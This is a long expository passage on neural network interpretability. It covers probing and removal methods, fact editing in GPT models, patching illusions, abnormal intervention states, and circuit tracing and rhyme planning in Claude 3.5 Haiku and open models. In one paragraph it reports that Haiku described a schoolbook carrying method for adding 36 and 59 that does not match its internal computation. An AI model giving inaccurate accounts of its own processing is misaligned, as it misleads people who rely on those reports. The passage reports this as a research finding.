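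Sharma and colleagues repeated the study with subject-verb agreement. They trained networks of the same design on artificial sentences with one subject, up to three phrases like "near the cabinets", and a final position for the verb. The nouns in those phrases were singular or plural at random, so only the subject determined the correct verb form. Accuracy was over 99% however many nouns intervened, and probes decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. In three of four networks, blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also sent some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

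They present this as the same gap between decodability and use, but the subject's number was both decodable and necessary. The number of intervening phrases is supposed to be decodable but idle, yet they report only that its probe failed on unfamiliar sentences, not what happened when they removed it.

Other studies have found similar gaps in larger networks. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a thing's broader category can often be read from Qwen3 14B, but that the directions involved only weakly control the words the model predicts. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both readability and control. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read a task's constraints from another type of network, but that removing the probes' directions did not do distinctly more harm than removing random ones.

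### Errors that removal can introduce

A small example shows how removal can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model has two activations, s for the subject's number and n for the number of the noun nearest the verb, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. It chooses the verb from s alone. To find out whether it also uses n, a researcher trains a probe for n on sentences in which the two nouns always have the same number. The probe has no way to tell s and n apart, so it gives them equal weight. Removing its direction turns (s, n) into

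((s − n)/2, (n − s)/2).

For "the keys to the cabinets", (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and the model can only guess the verb. The researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using the number of "cabinets". For "the keys to the cabinet", the removal leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the number of "cabinet" is as easy to read as before.

A careful researcher would use sentences in which the two numbers vary independently. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a weaker correlation can cause the same problem. Even if a property has its own activations that are enough to identify it perfectly, a probe trained to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin will also give weight to other information that happens to separate the hardest examples.

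They tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a certain property. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, without using the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Removing that property should not have affected the classifier, but it ended up guessing whenever the property was correlated with the right answer in the data used for removal. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used the property. Comparing with random directions doesn't catch this error, because a random direction is unlikely to coincide with the information the task requires. Stopping the removal early could even make a classifier depend on a property it had previously ignored.

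This criticism is weaker against the agreement studies. BERT needs information about number to choose the right verb form. Lasri and colleagues also found that removing the verb's number directions from the noun, or the noun's from the verb, did not hurt BERT's performance. If the procedure destroyed a lot of unrelated information, these removals should have hurt performance too.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error in BERT, again using agreement. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets, and *selectivity* is how little it changes others. To measure them, they trained separate probes for the subject's number and for the number of the noun nearest the verb, using sentences in which the two were independent. If p is the probability that the first probe gives to "plural"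 after a removal, completeness is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the probe is completely undecided. For an intervention that replaces one number with the other, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the new number. Selectivity depends on how far the answer of the second probe moves. An overall score, the harmonic mean of the two, is low if either one is low. The table shows results for the last layer.

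| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove number by repeated probing, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Replace number, using the same probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Adjust the activations to change a non-linear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

After removal by repeated probing, the separate probe still favoured one number by about 83% to 17% on average. If a removal this incomplete doesn't change behaviour, that is weak evidence that the information is idle. Replacement using the same probes was much more complete. No method did well in every layer. Adjusting the activations with a non-linear probe worked best up to layer 9, and replacement along linear directions worked best after that.

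Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the idea of removing number. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence with the opposite number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. A state without number is therefore unlike anything the model or the separate probe has encountered, and the low completeness may partly reflect how the probe responds to such states. If Solinsky and Pakhomov are right that some models represent the singular as the absence of a plural mark, removing the mark changes plural to singular, which produces a state that ordinary sentences also produce.

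Better methods of removal have changed some results. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing for three properties with the original procedure and two more precise ones. In two of the three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure, which would suggest that the model did not use the property. Random removal never did more damage than the more precise procedures. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports an intervention with perfect completeness on agreement tasks in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70m, and a better overall score than older methods on nearly all of them. These scores still depend on probes to measure what an intervention has changed. A probe's direction may also be the wrong one to push along. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the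 features a truthfulness probe weights most are mostly not those that drive the model's answer.

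## Stored facts and the limits of successful editing

The experiments on Othello and grammatical number changed what a network represented about its current input. Language models also store facts that they use across many inputs, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In 2022, researchers changed single facts by editing a model's weights, and the edited models gave the new answer almost every time. Others have since found that such edits also work in parts of the model that do not seem to store the original fact.

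### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. On the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and answers "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
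2. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that encode the subject's name. The model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
3. On the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded state, from one word in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that state carries something that helps the model to answer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output.

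Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a *feed-forward* part, which processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running total for the word. Restoring feed-forward results at the end of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention results. When Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward parts in their noisy state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those layers must act through feed-forward parts higher up. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

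### Writing a new fact into the weights

They tested this idea by editing the last matrix of weights in one feed-forward part. They treated this matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the pattern of activations for "Eiffel Tower", and the value is what the model recalls about the tower. Moving the tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find k by averaging the activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" over a set of short random contexts.
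2. Search for a value v that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but changes its continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
3. Replace W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the key for the tower now returns the new value.

A memory with two-number keys and one-number values can show how an edit affects other facts. Positive values mean Paris and negative values mean Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 1), the Colosseum has (1, −1), and the weights are (0, 1), so the memory returns 1 for the tower and −1 for the Colosseum. Leaving C aside, the formula subtracts (1, 1) from the weights to change the tower's value to −1. The new weights, (−1, 0), return −1 for both landmarks. The Colosseum keeps its value because its key is at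 right angles to the tower's. If the Louvre had the key (2, 1), the edit would have moved it to Rome as well, changing its value from 1 to −2. C limits such side effects by turning the change away from directions that many keys share.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for similar subjects, for which that answer remained correct.

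| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | Old answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Further training with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Matrix edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The perfect score for the original wording is weak evidence about content, because the researchers chose v to produce the new answer. The other two columns are better evidence, since they show that the edit also works with other wordings and mostly leaves answers about similar subjects unchanged.

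### What a changed belief should change

Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would expect to hear Italian at its foot and would no longer go to Paris to see it. If the edit gives the model a state with that content, the state should have similar consequences.

Some text from edited models looks promising. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the method's limits, quotes an edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These statements fit a medical career, but they could also come from a loose association between Curie and medical words. Nothing supported the vaccine claim, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models make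 up such plausible details.

Edits do worse on the stricter test of whether a fact's logical consequences change with it. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in one direction only. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites two studies from the same year, by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, in which changing one fact often failed to change others that depend on it.

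*Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists the internal features that appear and disappear most strongly when an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appear, and features for French history disappear. The edit therefore affects more than the single word "Rome". But a mere association with Rome would activate the same features, so they do not show that the model would draw the right conclusions about the tower.

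These failures are evidence against the view that an edit gives the model a belief like a person's. They are weaker evidence that the edited state differs from the one it replaced. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores the two directions of a fact separately even before any edit, so the original fact may have had equally narrow effects. To find out, researchers would have to compare each consequence of the edited fact with the corresponding consequence of the original.

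### Edits that work in the wrong place

If tracing shows where a model keeps a fact, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues found roughly this pattern on average, since their edits carried over best to other wordings in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

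(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

At layer 6, where researchers usually edit this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. It was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These correlations are low partly because the scores varied little. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in that one layer. Even so, successful editing does not confirm the tracing results, because edits succeeded in almost every layer, including those where tracing found little sign of the fact.

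Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

The results undermine the common inference that if changing part of a network changes its behaviour, that part held the content. A newspaper can fix a wrong figure in every copy by correcting the printing plate, even if the mistake began in the reporter's draft. In a transformer, each layer adds to a running total, and Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that the answer can be controlled from that layer, but not that the layer held the old fact.

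The edits have the same limit as evidence about the 1990 claim that stored propositions have no separate causal role. Researchers can add a proposition to weights that store many others, and its effects are largely its own, but this does not show that the original proposition's effects were also separate.

A direction can also carry readable information without giving control. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. A probe could read a target property from early in training onward, but adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun notes that this is not evidence against weight edits, which change the model itself.

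### A patch that works through a silent unit

Interventions on activations can mislead in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and

output = 2 × second unit + third unit.

The first unit is not connected to the output. The second is connected but is 0 on every input. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on input 1 while copying in different parts of the hidden state from a run on input 5.

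| Part copied from the run on 5 | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch has to make the sum of the first two units equal 5, as in the other run. The sum starts at 1, so the patch adds 2 to each unit, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two runs differ along the direction (1, 1, 0) only in the unconnected first unit, but the patch turns this difference into activity in the second unit, which is normally inactive. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input through the network. The parasite features described earlier arise in much the same way, except that there the patch interfered with an activation the model was already using.

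Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John then gave some milk to someone, and it has to supply the missing name, "Mary". It relies on a signal about which of the two names comes first. Although earlier research had found that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little to this task, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the signal there, and also in the running total after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

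| Place | Direction found by the search | Same direction, unconnected part removed | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the running total, the direction's effect hardly depends on its unconnected part, and patching everything has a similar effect. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears without the unconnected part, and patching all the activations makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Many such directions can exist because the layer's last matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so it ignores at least 2,304 independent directions. The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the feed-forward weights with random numbers, so nothing the model had learned in that layer could explain the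 effect.

Makelov and colleagues obtained similar results with facts. Copying the activation along a single direction from "The Colosseum is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" could change the answer to "Rome", although copying all the feed-forward activations had almost no effect. They also showed that the matrix edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention fails without the direction's unconnected part. This would explain why edits succeed in layers that do not hold the fact, because they open a path the model did not use before. The edit is meant to change the model, so Makelov and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, but it is a mistake to conclude from the edit's success that the fact was stored there.

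### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test from the table, removing the unconnected part of a direction, to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the right answer would fail the test too.

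That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Scaling it up to length 1 first, as is usual in patching, raises the output to 5. But the connected part of (1, 1, 0) points in the same direction, so it also gives 5 after scaling. Without scaling, both patches lose most of their effect. The test therefore cannot distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward part has hundreds of outputs.

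Wu and colleagues also argue that the copying network has more than one correct description. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden units gives an equivalent network in which the direction (1, 1, 0) plays the role of the third unit. They think this description is unlikely to be right for a real model, because the feed-forward part would have to contain two strong signals that almost exactly cancel. Similar signals would probably also appear in every feed-forward part between two components that exchange information. The result with random weights supports their view, since a description that fits an untrained network equally well does not explain what the model learned.

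The two groups also disagree about the experiments. The patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so one part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the work on facts is more damaging. The search used a single pair of facts, so it only had to find a direction that makes the model repeat the other prompt's answer, and that direction might not work for any other fact. The experiment with names avoids this problem because the researchers tested the direction on new names and sentence patterns.

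### States the network never enters

In the copying network, the correct patch and the misleading one both produce hidden states that no input can produce. The first and third units normally have the same value, but after the correct patch they are 1 and 5. An interchange intervention inserts only values that occur on real inputs, as Geiger and colleagues note, but those values may not occur together with the rest of the state on any real input.

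Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Copying coordinates between normal states is certain to produce another normal state only if the normal states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produced abnormal states in practice.

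An abnormal state is harmless if its abnormality doesn't affect later processing, as with the mismatch between 1 and 5. It is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B, classifying an input as A if the sum of three units is positive. To change a classification from B to A, a researcher uses a common form of steering, adding the average A state minus the average B state to the activations one layer earlier.

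| Input | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering works in both cases, but in the first case it works only through the third unit, which is never active on a normal input. In that case, the researcher gets the expected answer but learns nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

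The abnormal activity can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. When this input is 0, the steered network still chooses A, so a test in that context alone would miss the effect. When it is 1, the steered network chooses C, which an unsteered network would not choose for any of the inputs in the table.

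Whether an abnormal state undermines an experiment depends on what the experiment is meant to show. The impossible Othello positions were useful because no game leads to them and the edited model still predicted the right moves. The copying network provides no similar support for (1, 1, 0), because its output weights alone explain why the patch works.

Grant and colleagues propose keeping interventions closer to normal states by adding a penalty to the search for a direction. The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from the average of normal states with the same content. On a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the patched states more normal without making the patches less accurate. In small artificial networks, directions found with a version of this penalty worked better on classes left out of the search. The penalty does not guarantee that inactive parts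 of the network stay inactive, and the researchers have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. They recommend reporting how far each intervention moved the network from its normal states and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

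## Intermediate steps and planned words in language models

Fodor was struck by the fact that one thought tends to cause another when the first is a reason to accept the second. Most of the experiments described so far changed one state and measured the output. An inference also has at least one intermediate state, which is caused by one thought and causes another. For example, someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may think first of Texas, which the question doesn't mention, and then of Austin. If a language model answers this way, a researcher can replace the intermediate step and check whether the model's answer follows from the replacement.

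*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. It also found states that seem to represent a rhyming word before the model writes the line that ends with it. Such a state is more like an intention than a belief, because the words the model writes later can fulfil it or fail to.

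### Finding features and linking them into a graph

Most earlier experiments started with a content and searched for its vehicle. Lindsey and colleagues divided up the model's processing first and asked afterwards what each piece was about. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts. For Haiku it has 30 million units, called *features*, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero. On average, 235 are active for each word or word fragment.
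2. Label the active features by reading the texts that activate them and listing the words they make more probable. Group those with related labels, such as several features for Texas.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one:

contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B.

4. Discard the features and connections that matter least to the answer. The rest form a graph of the steps from prompt to answer.

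The graph describes a simplified, imperfect copy of the model. The copy's features fail to account for about 22% of the feed-forward outputs in Haiku. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the copy chose the same next word as the original for only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. When the researchers study a single prompt, they add fixed corrections for these errors so that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, but the copy may still reach that output by different steps. The method also holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information passes from one word to another but not why the model attended to the earlier word.

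Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote the word "Austin".

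To check these connections, the researchers inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku produce words that were not capitals.

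Not all of these results count as independent confirmation. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention held fixed, an intervention is nearly certain to confirm a direct connection in the graph. If A activates B and B activates C, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically, so the real test is the effect on C and on the model's output. The label "say Austin" is also based partly on the feature's effects, so the two should be expected to match. The "Texas" features are a better case because the researchers can label them from the texts that activate them, and they chose all their labels before measuring the effects of interventions.

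In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran Haiku on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A person who knew the state capitals but believed that Dallas is in California would give the same answer.

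They also obtained the corresponding capital when they activated features for other places. When the place was not a US state, they had to activate its features more strongly, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the steps this prompt triggers. They present these cases as existence proofs, so the cases do not show how often Haiku answers such questions in two steps.

### Two routes to the same answer

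The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin", which bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both the two-step inference and a shortcut, perhaps because Dallas and Austin often occur together in its training text.

A shortcut makes a replacement harder to interpret. For example, in a small invented model, the score for "Austin" is twice the Texas activation plus a direct contribution from Dallas, which is the shortcut. The score for "Sacramento" is twice the California activation, and the model outputs the city with the higher score.

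| Direct contribution from Dallas | Texas | California | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Austin |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Sacramento |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Austin |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Austin |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Sacramento |

Replacing Texas with California at its natural strength changes the answer only if the shortcut is weak. Setting Texas to −1 produces "Sacramento" even if the shortcut is strong. A researcher who used only this larger edit would get the predicted answer in both cases and could not tell whether the middle step normally determines the answer.

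Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they often have to set features to negative values or activate new ones well above their typical level. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so they need larger changes to compensate. This is plausible, because the features leave out much of the model's activity. But large edits can also push a network into states it never normally enters, and they can override a shortcut. The swap to California is therefore good evidence that the Texas features have effects that suit their content, which is the fit reading of Fodor's claim. It is weaker evidence for the success reading, because the shortcut might have produced "Austin" without the Texas features.

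The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could also stand for several steps in the model that the graph leaves out, because a feature in the copy can contribute directly to many later layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of copy on the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark". In a version whose features each contribute to only one layer, one path ran through seven successive features for Copenhagen. The version that Lindsey and colleagues used merged these into features in the first layer and hid a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other.

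### The same step in other contexts

A single prompt about Dallas provides little evidence about a state's effects in other circumstances. Haiku's arithmetic features provide better evidence. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit. The second set includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

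This feature is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a list of academic references, Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This change matches the content of the new feature, since 9 plus 9 is 18.

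The effects of an intermediate result also depend on what the task requires. When Haiku evaluates (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would in a simple addition. Other features represent that a multiplication remains, and Haiku uses the 9 to reach 27. The effects of a belief similarly depend on a person's other mental states.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", found on an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the prompt's language each time. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as on their original prompt before the answer changed. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Features for the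 operation and for the word it applies to thus have separate effects, much as Fodor expected of the constituents of a thought.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. This description was wrong, because the model's features do not work that way. The effects of its internal steps still fit what those steps represented.

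### A rhyme before its line

In the poetry experiment, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, rather than only when it reached the end of that line.

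The researchers inhibited the features for both words at the line break and activated a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at any other position had no effect. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not always plan, or the features may not cover every word.

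The interventions also changed how the line reached its ending. The rabbit features promote features for comparisons, which promote the word "like". When the researchers inhibited the rabbit features, Haiku changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". After a first line about boxes of books, activating the rabbit features produced a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Another line ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represent the animal and not just the word.

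### Preparing for a word

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it has an internal state that causes a particular later word or concept (*forward planning*) and also causes the model to write a context that prepares for it (*backward planning*). They argue that predicting a model's future words from its activations is not enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead without needing a plan.

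The choice between "a" and "an" is a small example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", "an" is right if "accountant" follows. Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, the largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five made it more probable. Both changes had the same effects in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, even though these models often chose the wrong article.

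A simple association between "accountant" and "an" does not explain this. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, multiplying the features for the planned word helped no more often than it harmed. Much of the effect therefore passed through intermediate features that promote the article. The effect also fits a state that represents the word "accountant" better than one that represents only the profession. A state that represented only the profession would not favor "an", since "a bookkeeper" would fit as well.

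The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. The 14-billion-weight model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines. An intervention can therefore change the words before a rhyme without those changes making the rhyme more likely.

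Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they averaged the activations for lines ending in that rhyme, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added 1.5 times the difference at one position near the end of the first line. When they steered Gemma2 9B from "-ing" towards "-ight", its second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often with steering as the correct one did without it.

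Their test for backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second, then checks whether the model still supplies a word with the intended rhyme. All the models, even the smallest, did so more often than chance. However, the topic of a poem could produce the same result. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, and a model that sees only the second line may complete it with "light" because the line is about the moon. Steering doesn't entirely remove this problem, because lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" probably share topics as well as sounds. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is stricter, though the strong steering they used could have hidden a small advantage of the altered line.

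### Where the model keeps the rhyme

The position of an effective intervention matters because even a model that does not plan ahead must use the first line's rhyme. It could use the last word of that line only when it needs to produce a rhyme. Changing the state at that word would then change the rhyme, but it would show only that the model uses earlier text.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the last word with the line break in models from three families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, and did so better in larger models. The researchers then replaced states with those from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows the percentage of second lines that took on the new rhyme when they replaced a position's state in every layer.

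| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on the line break. Replacing the last word changed the rhyme in its early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as replacing the line break began to affect the rhyme. Replacing the line break in a single layer had the greatest effect at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads, which move information between positions. Replacing only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

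The other models' states at the line break carry information about the rhyme that the models do not seem to use. Ma and Rui suggest that it may accumulate there through attention. It could also be a spare copy that matters only when the line's last word is unavailable to the model. Replacing the state at the line break alone would not reveal such a copy. The experiments could also overstate planning, because they measured the final rhyme and not whether the preceding words prepared for it. One altered couplet about laughing children ended "until they all became a toy", which looks more like a late search for a rhyme than a plan.

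Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the original position experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Activating features for a new rhyme had an effect almost only at the last position before the rhyming word. When Jacopin intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the chosen word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme at the end stayed the same. These features therefore act as if their content were "say this word now" rather than "end the line with this word".

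Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that act immediately, so the search could have missed a plan. To avoid this, Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes the results to limit how far the finding about Haiku generalises, not to refute it, because Haiku is much larger.

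### Events in stories

A story can depend on developments much further ahead than the end of a line. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 stories with four newer open models, including Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They had another model mark 23,355 important events and label each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. They then trained probes on activations from the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

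For at least the next four events, the probes did better than a baseline based on how common each label was. Because a reader can also guess what will happen from the text so far, Jung and colleagues trained comparable predictors on numerical summaries of that text. The probes beat both main text-based predictors only for the next event. For later events, the information in the activations may just reflect what the story has already made likely.

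They then steered OLMo along the direction that a probe used to predict changes in relationships. At the two highest strengths, adding the direction increased the share of such events and subtracting it reduced the share, though the quality of the stories dropped somewhat. In a smaller trial with Gemma, steering did not give similar control, although Gemma's future events had been the easiest to predict.

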